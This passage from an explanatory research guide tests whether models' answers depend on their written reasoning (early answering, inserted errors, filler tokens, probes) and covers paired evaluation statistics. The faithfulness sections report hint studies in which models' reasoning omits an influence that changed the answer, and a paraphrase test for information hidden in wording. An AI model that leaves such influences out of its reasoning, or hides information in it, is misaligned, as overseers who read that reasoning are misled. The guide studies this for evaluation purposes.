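However, a required language may still lower accuracy after a model has practised using it. DeepSeek-R1 tended to mix languages in its reasoning, so its developers added a reward during training for keeping to one. They reported that this made the model slightly less accurate. Unfamiliarity is unlikely to fully explain the drop, because the model had practised the required form during training. Mixing languages may have helped it a little, or the extra reward may have interfered with learning to answer correctly.

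## Does the answer depend on the reasoning the model writes?

On questions that take several steps, a model's answer usually depends on the reasoning it writes. On easier questions, it can often give the same answer without that text. Even reasoning that a model needs can leave out something that influenced the answer, so three claims need separate tests:

| Claim | A test of it |
|---|---|
| Writing helps because extra tokens give the model more computation, whatever they say | Replace the reasoning with meaningless tokens |
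| What the text says helps | Cut the text short, insert a mistake or reword it |
| The text truthfully reports how the model reached its answer | Plant an influence on the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it |

Direct answering removes both the extra tokens and their content, so it can't distinguish between the first and second claims. Experiments that limit the reasoning's length or form don't test the third claim, because they measure whether the answer is right, not whether the explanation is true.

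### Four tests from 2023

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice benchmarks and checked whether its answers changed. The model's reasoning averaged four sentences, far less than a current reasoning model writes.

In the early-answering test, researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for an answer. If that answer matched the one it gave after the full reasoning, the remaining sentences hadn't changed it.

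In the second test, another model rewrote one sentence so that it contained a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the right answer is 7.2%. After the inserted sentence changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, evidently using the altered text. That wasn't an option, and the model chose 4.67%.

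The table shows five of the eight benchmarks. The last two columns give, roughly, the average share of altered runs in which the answer differed from the original, from 0 (never) to 1 (always).

| Benchmark | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed by early answering | Changed by mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
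| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Removing all the reasoning changed the answer on more than 60% of the AQuA questions, but on fewer than 10% of those in ARC Easy and two other science sets. On ARC Easy, the answer could have changed on at most about 8% of questions, however much the model relied on its reasoning. The model was 96% accurate both with and without the reasoning, so it was wrong on about 4% of questions in each condition, and its two answers can differ only where at least one of them is wrong. The title of a follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024), points to this kind of problem.

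An answer can also depend on the reasoning without becoming more accurate. On LogiQA, making the model answer early often changed its answer, yet reasoning raised accuracy by only one point. On HellaSwag, reasoning lowered accuracy by almost five points. Comparing only accuracy would miss much of this dependence, because new right answers and new wrong ones cancel out.

The mistake test is harder to interpret when the answer stays the same. The model may have ignored the altered sentence, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it. Reasoning models often check their work, so the second explanation is more likely for them than it was for a model that wrote four sentences of reasoning.

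The third test was for hidden codes. If word choice or punctuation carried useful information that readers can't see, rewording the text should destroy that information. Lanham and colleagues had another model paraphrase the beginning of the reasoning without seeing the question, then let the original model finish. They reworded only the beginning because the last sentences usually state the answer, and a paraphrase would repeat it. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost all the benchmarks.

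Finally, they replaced the reasoning with dots, up to the length of the longest reasoning the model had written for the question. Accuracy didn't rise on any benchmark and fell slightly on some, which is consistent with the dots test by Wei and colleagues. For this model, extra tokens alone didn't explain the benefit of reasoning.

How much the answer depended on the written reasoning also varied with the model. On seven of the eight benchmarks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, the answers depended less on the reasoning as the models grew and as the sums became easier, presumably because the steps help less when a model can already do the sum directly.

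### How to read an early-answering curve

Suppose a tester interrupts a model's reasoning at several points and forces it to answer. These are invented results for two sets of 100 questions:

| Share of the reasoning the model has written | Multi-step sums: correct | Recall questions: correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 90 |
| 25% | 42 | 90 |
| 50% | 61 | 90 |
| 100% | 85 | 90 |

On the sums, the full reasoning adds 55 correct answers, and stopping it halfway would lose 24 of them. The curve doesn't show why the later text helps, because each cut removes both tokens and information. To separate the two, the tester could replace the missing half with dots of the same length. If the score stayed at 61, the same as with half the reasoning, the extra tokens alone would not be enough to raise it.

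The flat curve for the recall questions shows that the model can reach the same average accuracy with none of its reasoning, on these questions and with this way of forcing an answer, but individual answers may have changed. The reasoning could have fixed six wrong answers and spoiled six right ones, and the score would still be 90. This is a reason to record how often the answers match those given with the full reasoning, as Lanham and colleagues did, as well as how often they are right.

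The curve can also be flat when the model does useful checking. The model may settle on an answer early and use the rest of its reasoning to look for errors. If the answer was already right, checking doesn't change it, and the curve stays flat.

The tester can find out whether the check works by planting an error before it. Suppose the tester does this on the 90 recall questions the model got right. The model then gets 20 right if it must answer immediately after the error, and 70 if it can continue reasoning. The later text accounts for the 50 additional correct answers, even though removing it from the undamaged reasoning didn't lower the score. So reasoning that is unnecessary on a normal run can still help the model recover from an error.

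### When reasoning models reach their answers

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) repeats the early-answering test on two reasoning models. It also uses probes, small programs trained to predict the answer from a model's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally at each token). On MMLU, forced answers and probes were both highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, but a monitor that read only the text couldn't identify the answer until later. On harder questions, the probes improved more gradually during the reasoning, which suggests that the models needed the reasoning steps.

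The study calls reasoning "performative" when the answer is settled early, but the evidence doesn't establish that the reasoning is performative. The tests show that the answer was available before the text stated it, and a model checking an early answer could produce the same result.

A related question is how much a model writes after it has stated the right answer. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, split each response at its line breaks and calculated

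ratio of the first correct step = number of the step where the right answer first appears ÷ total number of steps

If the right answer first appears in step 12 of 20, the ratio is 0.6. A ratio of 1 means the model stopped as soon as it had the answer. The measurement covered three small reasoning models on MATH-500 and included only responses that ended with the right answer. Each model continued past the first appearance of the answer in over half of these responses. In one example, the model reached the answer after 500 tokens and then wrote another 452. Qwen3-8B, the most capable of the three, was not much better at stopping than the weakest.

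*TRACES* (2026) also finds that models often state the right answer very early and then keep writing. Steps that restated the problem or recalled a definition were common before that point and rarer afterwards, so the later text was at least different in kind.

Huang and colleagues call the steps after the first right answer redundant, but they needed the answer key to identify those steps. The model has no key to confirm that 540 is right when it first writes "540". A fair estimate of the waste would require stopping every response at its first proposed answer, right or wrong, and counting how many correct answers are lost.

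One paper argues that models have a usable signal for when to stop reasoning. Its search method extends several lines of reasoning at once and keeps those to which the model assigns the highest average probability per token. On 100 MATH-500 problems, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 92% with this search and 84% with ordinary sampling, and its responses shrank from 3,419 tokens to 2,609. The count for the search leaves out the lines of reasoning it discarded, so the model generated more tokens in total. The result also doesn't show that stopping at a better point caused the improvement, because the search may have chosen reasoning that was better from the beginning.

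Training gives stronger evidence that much of the text is unnecessary. Huang and colleagues included responses from a version of this search when they trained Qwen3-8B further. Its average response on MATH-500 fell from 5,640 tokens to 3,015, while accuracy rose from 94.4% to 95.0%. On the harder AIME 2025, average length fell from 18,342 tokens to 10,052, and accuracy fell from 67.3% to 66.6%. As with L1, these scores are for a retrained model rather than the original.

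### How far ahead the hidden states point

If a model has worked out its whole solution before writing it down, its early hidden states should contain the answer. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for such plans on 12 tasks, using Qwen3-32B and a smaller model they had trained on those tasks. They trained probes to predict the next few tokens, the total length of the reasoning and the final answer from the hidden state at each token.

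In the parity task, the model had to say whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. Both models counted through the list in writing. The table shows the probability that the probe assigned to the right answer near the end of the count. Guessing would give 50%.

| The model has just counted | Model trained on the tasks | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| The third-last digit | 51% | 52% |
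| The second-last digit | 51% | 51% |
| The last digit | 97% | 94% |

The whole list was in the prompt, so a model could have looked ahead and worked out the answer much earlier, but the probes found no sign of this. Accuracy on the parity questions was also close to chance when the model answered directly, although the theory of Tomlinson and colleagues allows a model to solve parity without writing anything. Here the answer seems to have depended on the written count.

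On knowledge questions, the probes could predict the answer from the first few tokens better than chance. These predictions were usually less accurate than the answers the model gave without reasoning, and much less accurate than those it gave after reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early signal is a rough impression of the answer, not a finished plan.

They then used that signal to decide when to skip the reasoning. If the probe was confident within the first five tokens, the model answered without thinking. With a strict threshold, Qwen3-32B skipped its reasoning on 16.2% of questions in a common-sense test, 12.4% of those in MMLU and none of the parity questions. Average accuracy across the tasks fell by only 0.03 points, so reasoning would have added almost nothing to accuracy on the questions where the model skipped it.

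A probe can miss information that the hidden states hold in a form it can't decode, so a near-chance result doesn't prove that no plan exists. A probe can also find information that the model never uses. The case for short-range planning is stronger because the other two predictions agree with it. The probes were poor at predicting text more than a few tokens ahead, and they predicted the total length reliably only where it followed from the length of the input.

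### Filler tokens

Filler tokens, such as dots, can in principle help a model because each one gives it another place to compute in parallel. But a dot is the same whatever the model has computed, so it can't carry a result back to the first layer as a written number such as "168" can. Filler therefore doesn't increase the number of steps the model can do in sequence.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, chose a task that suits this kind of work. The model gets a list of number pairs and has to decide whether any three add up to a multiple of 10 in both positions. Take (0,5), (7,5), (2,2) and (1,3). The last three work, since 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. A model can use the dots as follows:

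1. At each dot, one layer adds two of the entries.
2. The next layer looks for a third entry that completes the sum.
3. At the answer, the model checks whether any dot found a match.

The models were very small, with 34 million parameters and four layers, and were trained from scratch. On lists of 12 entries with three digits each, models with filler before the answer got every answer right. Models that had to answer immediately scored 66%, close to chance, even after five times as many passes through the training data.

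The small models had to learn to use the dots. Pfau and colleagues trained them on a mixture of dots and written solutions that broke the problem into independent sums. Models trained only on dots did no better than models that answered directly. The same was true of most models trained with written solutions in which each step built on the one before, as people's written reasoning usually does. Pfau and colleagues took this to explain why Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler, but they expected that later models might benefit from it.

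Some later models do gain from filler tokens without special training. In Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens*, Claude Opus 4.5 answered competition maths problems without writing any reasoning. Its score rose from 45% to 51% when the prompt included a row of counting numbers before the answer. Repeating the problem several times had a similar effect.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found larger gains in open models on questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" (74 + 6 = 80). The table shows the paper's best reported results for each task.

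| Model | Task | No filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | One fact plus a given number | 54% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Sum of two facts | 21% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3 | System of equations | 31% | 61% |
| Kimi K2 | Sum of two facts | 27% | 36% |
| Kimi K2 | System of equations | 18% | 36% |
| Kimi K2.5, thinking skipped | System of equations | 31% | 46% |

Kimi K2.5 is a reasoning model, but the other two are not, so training on long reasoning can't explain why filler helps. Size can't fully explain it either, since Qwen 3 480B, which is also very large, gained four points on a spelling task and nothing on addition.

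One objection is that filler changes the prompt, and models are sensitive to small prompt changes. Brauer and colleagues tested what happens at the filler tokens more directly. They took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, then copied the model's stored internal values at the filler dots from its run on the first question into its run on the second. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates for the next token, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The dots are identical in the two prompts, so only the computation at those positions can explain the change.

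A decoding method could also recover some of that computation from the hidden states at the filler tokens. It found intermediate values such as 74 and 6 in 82% to 94% of cases, with a language model picking the most likely value from a list of 50 candidates. When DeepSeek V3 got a sum of two facts wrong, the hidden states usually contained both numbers but not their sum, so in those cases the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

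Filler makes it possible to estimate how much of the benefit of reasoning comes from the extra tokens alone:

share reproduced by filler = (accuracy with filler − direct accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with written reasoning − direct accuracy)

In a second task by Pfau and colleagues, which involves matching pairs of numbers, the models scored 78.7% with direct answers, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with written steps. Filler therefore produced 14.9 of the 16.4 points gained with written steps, or about 91%. In the AQuA test by Lanham and colleagues, that share was about zero, since filler gave no gain while written reasoning gave 15 points. Both results are reasonable because the matching task splits into independent sums, while algebra problems usually need one result before the next.

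These results also make it harder to define a direct answer. When Brauer and colleagues told Kimi K2.5 not to reason in words and showed it examples with filler, it wrote the filler itself in 71% of attempts. On those attempts, its score on the equations rose from 28.7% to 45.8% when the filler was counting numbers. These responses contained no visible reasoning steps, but the model had more computation available than in a response that begins with the answer. Testers who report a "no reasoning" score should therefore state how many tokens came between the question and the answer, even if they were only dots.

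### Training on another problem's steps

Lanham and colleagues changed the text that a trained model was using, whereas Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, changed the text that models learned from. They trained small models from scratch to find routes through mazes. In the training data, each route came after a search record from A*, a standard route-finding method, listing every cell A* considered. A program could then check each line of the records the models wrote, which isn't possible with reasoning in ordinary language.

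One group of models trained on shuffled records, so each maze came with the record of a search through a different maze. The routes were still correct. Each model trained on 500,000 examples.

| Text before the route in training | Same kind of maze as in training | Mazes with long corridors | Open caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| The correct search record | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
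| A record from another maze | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |

The models trained on shuffled records never wrote a valid record for the maze they were given. They still found about as many routes as the models trained on correct records, and far more than those trained on routes alone. In a second set of models, trained on cave-like mazes, the model trained on shuffled records solved 89.1% of new cave-like mazes, compared with 56.2% for the model trained on correct records.

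Even models trained on correct records sometimes wrote an invalid record and then a correct route. On mazes like those in training, 97.7% of the correct routes came after a valid record. In a separate test on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, only 51.8% did. The strict standard may explain part of the drop, because one bad line invalidates a whole record, as one illegal move did in the Tower of Hanoi. A record with a single error can still contain most of the information needed to find the route.

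These results count against the idea that intermediate text helps only because it describes a correct method. *Position* (2025) argues more broadly against assuming that readable, correct steps cause correct answers. But the shuffled-record result doesn't show that models in general ignore their reasoning. Training on irrelevant records encourages a model to ignore their content, whereas a model trained on correct records can learn to rely on them.

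A further experiment fits that explanation. When Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled only some of the records, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the shuffled share approached 100%. A model can neither rely on the records nor safely ignore them when half are shuffled, but when all are shuffled it can ignore them and use their positions as other models use dots. Valmeekam and colleagues similarly conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. They report largely similar results after further training of Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model, but this still tests what a model can learn to do with such text. To find out whether an existing model uses its own reasoning, a tester has to alter that reasoning while the model is answering.

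### Necessary but incomplete, unnecessary but true

None of these tests shows whether the written reasoning truthfully describes how the model reached its answer. Suppose a prompt contains a long calculation and a note that a professor thinks the answer is 42. The model writes out the calculation, reaches a step with two plausible readings and, because of the note, picks the one that leads to 42. It never mentions the note. An early-answering curve would still rise steeply, because the model would have failed without the written steps.

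Researchers plant hints to test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. They ask each question with and without a hint, select the cases where the hint changed the answer, and check whether the reasoning acknowledges it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of such cases, while an earlier study by Chen and colleagues found 39% for the same model. The newer study gives three possible reasons for the gap: its hints were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and its judge accepted a broader range of statements as an acknowledgement. A rate that varies this much with the set-up is weak evidence of how often reasoning is truthful in general. Still, both studies show that the omission is common. Even at the higher rate, the reasoning did not mention the hint in about one in four of the cases where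 it changed the answer.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that R1's final answer does not always result from its reasoning chain, so even when the reasoning is sound, a reader can't assume that it produced the answer.

Conversely, written reasoning can be accurate even when the model doesn't need it. On some questions about tungsten and carbon, DeepSeek V3 gets 80 without writing any reasoning, and its hidden states contain 74, 6 and their sum. If it had written "tungsten is 74, carbon is 6, and 74 + 6 = 80", the sentence would have matched those values. But deleting it would not have changed the answer, so an early-answering test would have classed it as reasoning that made no difference.

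## How can a fair comparison be designed and read?

For a fair comparison, researchers give one model the same questions with and without the limit, keep everything else equal, and check which answers changed. Comparing a model's long responses with its short ones is not fair, because the model's own behavior determined which questions got long responses.

### Observed length and imposed length

When nothing limits a model, its longer responses are often less accurate than its shorter ones. Length need not be the cause, since models write more on hard questions. Here is an invented example with 1,000 long and 1,000 short responses:

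| Responses | Easy questions correct | Hard questions correct | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 194 of 200 (97%) | 320 of 800 (40%) | 514 of 1,000 (51%) |
| Short | 760 of 800 (95%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 820 of 1,000 (82%) |

The long responses score higher than the short ones on both easy and hard questions, yet they score 31 points lower overall. This is because 80% of the long responses are to hard questions, compared with 20% of the short ones. With an equal mix of easy and hard questions, the long responses would score 68.5% and the short ones 62.5%. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

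Comparing responses to the same question removes the difference in difficulty, but *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found that shorter responses were still generally more accurate. The likely reason is that mistakes make a response longer.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tried to remove this effect too. They sampled 25 models repeatedly on the same questions, then paired a short response with one at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan. For Qwen3-4B with thinking on, the raw correlation between length and accuracy was −0.252, but it nearly disappeared when the plan was held fixed. On MATH-500, the longer responses of 13 independently trained reasoning models were 0.5 points less accurate than the shorter ones, with a confidence interval from −1.0 to 0. For models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the longer responses were 1.9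 points more accurate. When longer responses did better, they tended to contain more checking, while restating and elaborating made no difference.

These pairs measure a narrower effect than a test with a limit does. A model with more room to reason can also drop a bad plan and try another, and pairing responses by plan excludes that benefit. To measure the effect of a limit, the tester has to impose it on every question, so that neither difficulty nor a lucky start decides which responses are short. The tester then has to keep all the responses in the analysis, because keeping only those that stayed within the limit would reintroduce selection bias.

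### Counting the answers that changed

When both conditions use the same questions, the tester can compare them question by question. Questions that the model gets right in both conditions, or wrong in both, don't help show which condition is better, so the exact McNemar test uses only those it gets right in one condition and wrong in the other. If the conditions are equally good, each of these questions is equally likely to favor either one.

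As Sun and colleagues reported, GPT-5.6 Sol lost eight Terminal-Bench tasks and gained five when it went from high to extra high effort. With 13 changed tasks, the calculation is

p = 2 × (chance of 5 or fewer heads in 13 tosses)

p = 2 × (1 + 13 + 78 + 286 + 715 + 1,287) ÷ 2^13 = 2 × 2,380 ÷ 8,192 ≈ 0.58

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get zero heads, one head, and so on up to five heads. The doubling allows for an equally uneven split in the other direction. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven 58% of the time, so the result is no evidence that the extra effort hurt.

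When Sun and colleagues closed the leak of reference fixes in SWE-Bench Pro, Sol at extra high effort lost eight of 44 tasks and gained none. Sol also lost eight tasks in the previous comparison, but this second split is too lopsided to attribute to chance (p = 2 ÷ 2^8 ≈ 0.008).

With few changed answers, the test can detect only very lopsided effects. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, reports that with nine changed pairs, the test has an 80% chance of a significant result only if the true split is about 91% to 9%. For a 3-to-1 split, the same chance requires about 30 changed pairs.

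### How many questions are enough

The usual target is a test that detects a real effect 80% of the time (80% power) at the 5% significance level. A formula given by Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, can be written as

questions needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (share of answers that change − difference²) ÷ difference²

Here 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. Suppose the tester wants to detect a difference of 3 points, and 15% of outcomes change between conditions:

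2.80² × (0.15 − 0.03²) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,300

In a test of that size, about 195 outcomes would change, with roughly 117 losses and 78 gains. If only 5% of outcomes changed, about 430 questions would be enough, and if 30% changed, about 2,600 would be needed. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) likewise notes that its gain of 3.0 points between two conditions that rarely disagreed was more informative than its gain of 3.5 points between two that often did.

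Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks, and the results changed on 13 of them in the comparison above. By the same formula, a test like this has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 11 points. Sol's score fell by 3.4 points, which is too small a difference for the test to detect reliably.

Software can get the sample size wrong by a factor of two. Many calculators assume that each condition uses different questions, and users may then apply a correction for pairing. Kotawala found that with three of five common formulas and tools, this shortcut gave 515 questions when 1,028 were needed. Grouped questions, such as translations of one problem, also provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the standard error on one reading test tripled once the calculation accounted for such groups.

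### What repeated runs add

Running the same condition twice shows how many answers change by chance alone. Averaging several runs per question also makes the comparison more precise. In an example by Miller where questions range evenly from impossible to certain, two runs per question cut the variance of the score by a third and four runs cut it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated what this means for comparing two typical models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems:

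| Analysis | Smallest difference that reaches significance |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run per question | 11 points |
| Paired, one run per question | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 2 to 4 points |

The programming benchmark DeepSWE has four runs per task, so Sun and colleagues could define a lost task more strictly, as one that the model solved at least once at the lower effort and failed all four times at the higher. Claude Sonnet 5 still lost 12 of 113 tasks and gained seven when it went from high to extra high effort. The exact test gives a p-value of about 0.36. Sun and colleagues say that such reversals occur at rates comparable to chance.

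Miller advises against removing the randomness by making the model always choose its most likely next token. A question that the model would get right 60% of the time can become a certain success, and one at 40% a certain failure, so expected scores differ more between questions. In one of his examples, this triples the smallest variance the tester can reach. For direct answers, a better solution is to use the probability of the right answer as the score, which requires no sampling but is only possible if the model's probabilities are available.

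### Ceiling effects

A limit can't show its effect on questions that the model solves easily under every condition. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, ran into this in a study of software revival, in which agents repair programs that no longer run or rebuild programs from written specifications. They gave Claude Opus 5 two of the rebuilding tasks at five effort levels:

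| Effort | Business management system | Cost | Technical drawing program | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 of 5 | $1.00 | 31 of 31 | $6.95 |
| Medium | 5 of 5 | $1.85 | 31 of 31 | $8.09 |
| High | 5 of 5 | $2.71 | 31 of 31 | $7.09 |
| Extra high | 5 of 5 | $4.37 | 31 of 31 | $13.36 |
| Maximum | 5 of 5 | $4.79 | 31 of 31 | $15.93 |

The identical scores are almost no evidence about whether effort matters, because the score was already perfect at low effort. Liu and colleagues had chosen the drawing program because it seemed to leave room for improvement. It first scored 29 of 31 at all five effort levels. The same two operations failed each time, which led them to check the scoring program, and they found that its faults had caused both failures.

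A fair comparison starts with a pilot test to find questions the model solves some of the time. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that accuracy varied with reasoning length mainly on such questions, and hardly at all on the easiest or hardest. The final comparison should exclude the pilot runs. Otherwise, a tester might pick questions the model failed at low effort and compare those same failures with new runs at high effort. Some of the failures were due to chance, so high effort would appear to help even if it did nothing.

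A flat result can also mean that the setting never took effect. Liu and colleagues checked that their five effort levels produced five different requests to the provider, but their software put the output cap for GLM-5.3 flash into a field that the provider accepted and ignored, so the early runs had no cap. Comparing the longest response with the cap is a quick way to catch this error.

### Finding the answer in the response

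A scoring program has to find the model's answer before marking it, and limits on reasoning change where the answer appears. For AIME problems, Sun and colleagues accepted only the model's last boxed answer, a rule that rejects a correct answer anywhere else. Fan read the answer field of a JSON response and, if that failed, took the last number in the text, which can give credit for a number that wasn't the model's answer.

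Looser rules are riskier. Wang and Reid report that checks that only look for matching text can have false-positive rates of 50% to 64% when measured against language-model judges. Searching a whole response for the right number also tends to favour long responses, because they contain more numbers.

Testers should use the same rule to extract answers in every condition and count how often it finds none. A person should also mark a random sample from each condition without knowing which condition each answer came from. Scoring faults seem more likely to reject correct work than to accept incorrect work. Liu and colleagues logged 28 faults in their scoring programs, of which 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. They had first blamed the model in all but one case. A useful warning sign was that several models independently gave the same "wrong" answer.

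### What to hold equal

Two conditions can be "equal" in several ways, and the right choice depends on what the tester wants to know.

| Held equal | Suitable question | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens | Does one form of reasoning work better than another? | Steps written in the answer |
| All generated tokens | Which way of writing makes the best use of the same output? | Text the model rereads between calls |
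| Cost | What does a buyer get for the same money? | Waiting time |
| Time | Which condition does best by a deadline? | Number of attempts run in parallel |

A shared cap doesn't equalise use, so the tester has to report what each condition actually used.

The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. For GPT-5.6 Luna on Terminal-Bench, the policy of raising effort only after a failure, which Sun and colleagues tested, cost 8.2% more in provider charges than always using extra high effort. It cost 5.1% less once they included the user's time:

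full cost = provider charges + hourly wage × tokens generated ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second)

The estimate values the user's time at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour. At 100 tokens per second, a response of 36,000 tokens takes six minutes, which adds about $3.35. This assumes the user does nothing else while waiting, so it probably overstates the cost for people who leave agents running in the background.

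The best control is to choose the measure before the test and also record the other three. Comparing at several budgets also shows whether the ranking holds at only one.

### Prompts that favour one condition

A limit often comes with unusual wording or inserted text, which could lower the score even if the model had plenty of room to reason. Wang and Reid tested whether a model would have produced on its own their longer rewrites of its reasoning. A standard procedure for accepting or rejecting proposed tokens rejected the first token in all 335 rewrites, so the text differed from the model's usual output from the start, regardless of its content.

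When the prompt states the limit, the control is a sham limit, which has the same wording but a number too high to matter. When the test involves inserted text, the tester can use the same procedure to paste the model's own unedited reasoning back in. If the score is then lower than in a normal run, the procedure itself is lowering it.

Prompt tuning can also favour one condition. Suppose a tester tries ten prompts for the limited condition and keeps the best, but tries only one for the unlimited condition. If the ten prompts are equally good and chance shifts each score by about 2 points, the best will still score about 3 points above the average, which could hide a real loss of 3 points. The tester should try the same number of prompts for each condition, using questions that don't appear in the final test, and fix the chosen prompts before that test. Where one condition needs much longer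 instructions, a control like Fan's matched prose can separate out the effect of the extra demands.

### A worked design: does a 1,000-token limit lower mathematical ability?

A limit doesn't change the model, so a fair comparison can start with the problems the model solves with plenty of room and count how many it can still solve in 1,000 tokens, including both reasoning and answer.

The tester uses a pilot to select 1,300 problems that the model sometimes solves and usually writes more than 1,000 tokens on. Another 200 problems, which the model always finishes in far fewer tokens, serve as a check. The limit should not affect these, so a drop in accuracy on them would point to the prompt or the scoring as the cause.

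Every problem then goes through five conditions:

| Condition | Limit stated in the prompt | What the software does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | None | Stops at 32,000 tokens | Normal performance |
| Sham limit | 30,000 tokens | Stops at 32,000 tokens | The effect of the wording |
| Silent cap | None | Stops at 1,000 tokens | The effect of a cut-off |
| Announced cap | 1,000 tokens | Stops at 1,000 tokens | Whether the model can adapt |
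| Reserved answer | None | Ends the reasoning at 970 tokens and allows 30 for the answer | Whether the model already had the answer |

The last condition requires a model whose reasoning the tester can interrupt. Thirty tokens are enough to state a number but leave little room to keep solving the problem.

The model answers each problem four times per condition. The tester mixes the order of the conditions, so that a change in the provider's service can't affect only one of them. All conditions share one scoring rule, and a person checks a blind sample from each. For every response, the tester records:

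- the date, the problem, the condition and the run
- the number of reasoning tokens and of all tokens
- whether the response hit the limit
- whether the scoring program found an answer, and whether it was right
- the cost and the time taken

Before the test, the tester names the announced cap against the sham limit as the main comparison, since those two prompts differ only in the number. With four runs, each problem has an average score in each condition instead of a simple right or wrong, so the analysis uses the difference between the two averages for each problem:

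effect = average of the 1,300 differences

standard error = standard deviation of the differences ÷ √1,300

If the standard deviation is 35 points, the standard error is about 1 point and the margin of error about 2 points either way.

The table shows invented scores, in percent, for the 1,300 longer problems.

| Unlimited | Sham limit | Silent cap | Announced cap | Reserved answer | Conclusion the pattern supports |
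|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 74 | 73 | 73 | 74 | The model usually has its answer within 1,000 tokens, and what it writes afterwards adds little. |
| 74 | 74 | 35 | 73 | 50 | The model can solve these problems in 1,000 tokens, but only if it knows about the limit. |
| 74 | 74 | 35 | 37 | 72 | The model reaches the answers in time, but the cap cuts it off before it states them. |
| 74 | 74 | 35 | 45 | 44 | Many of these problems take this model more than 1,000 tokens. |
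| 74 | 64 | 72 | 63 | 73 | The wording of the limit lowers the score, and the lack of room does not. |
| 99 | 99 | 98 | 99 | 99 | The problems are too easy to reveal a loss. |

Only the fourth pattern supports the claim that the limit lowers what the model can do. Even then, the tester should check how many responses finished under the announced cap. If most hit the cap, the model didn't adapt to the limit and might have solved more problems with a shorter method.

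Real results will probably mix these patterns. Suppose the model scores 74 with no limit, 73 with the sham limit, 35 with the silent cap, 60 with the announced cap, and 52 with the silent cap plus room reserved for the answer. The wording lowers the score by about 1 point, which is within the margin of error. The silent cap lowers it by 39 points, and reserving room for the answer recovers 17 of them, so a large part of that loss came from answers the model had reached but was cut off before stating. The announced cap lowers the score by 13 points compared with the sham limit. The tester can report that the model's score on these problems drops by about 13 points when it is told it has only 1,000 tokens and is held to that limit.

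If the main comparison instead shows a fall of 1 point with a margin of error of 2 points, the tester can't report that the limit has no effect. The result is compatible with anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 1, and whether a loss of 3 points matters depends on how the model will be used.
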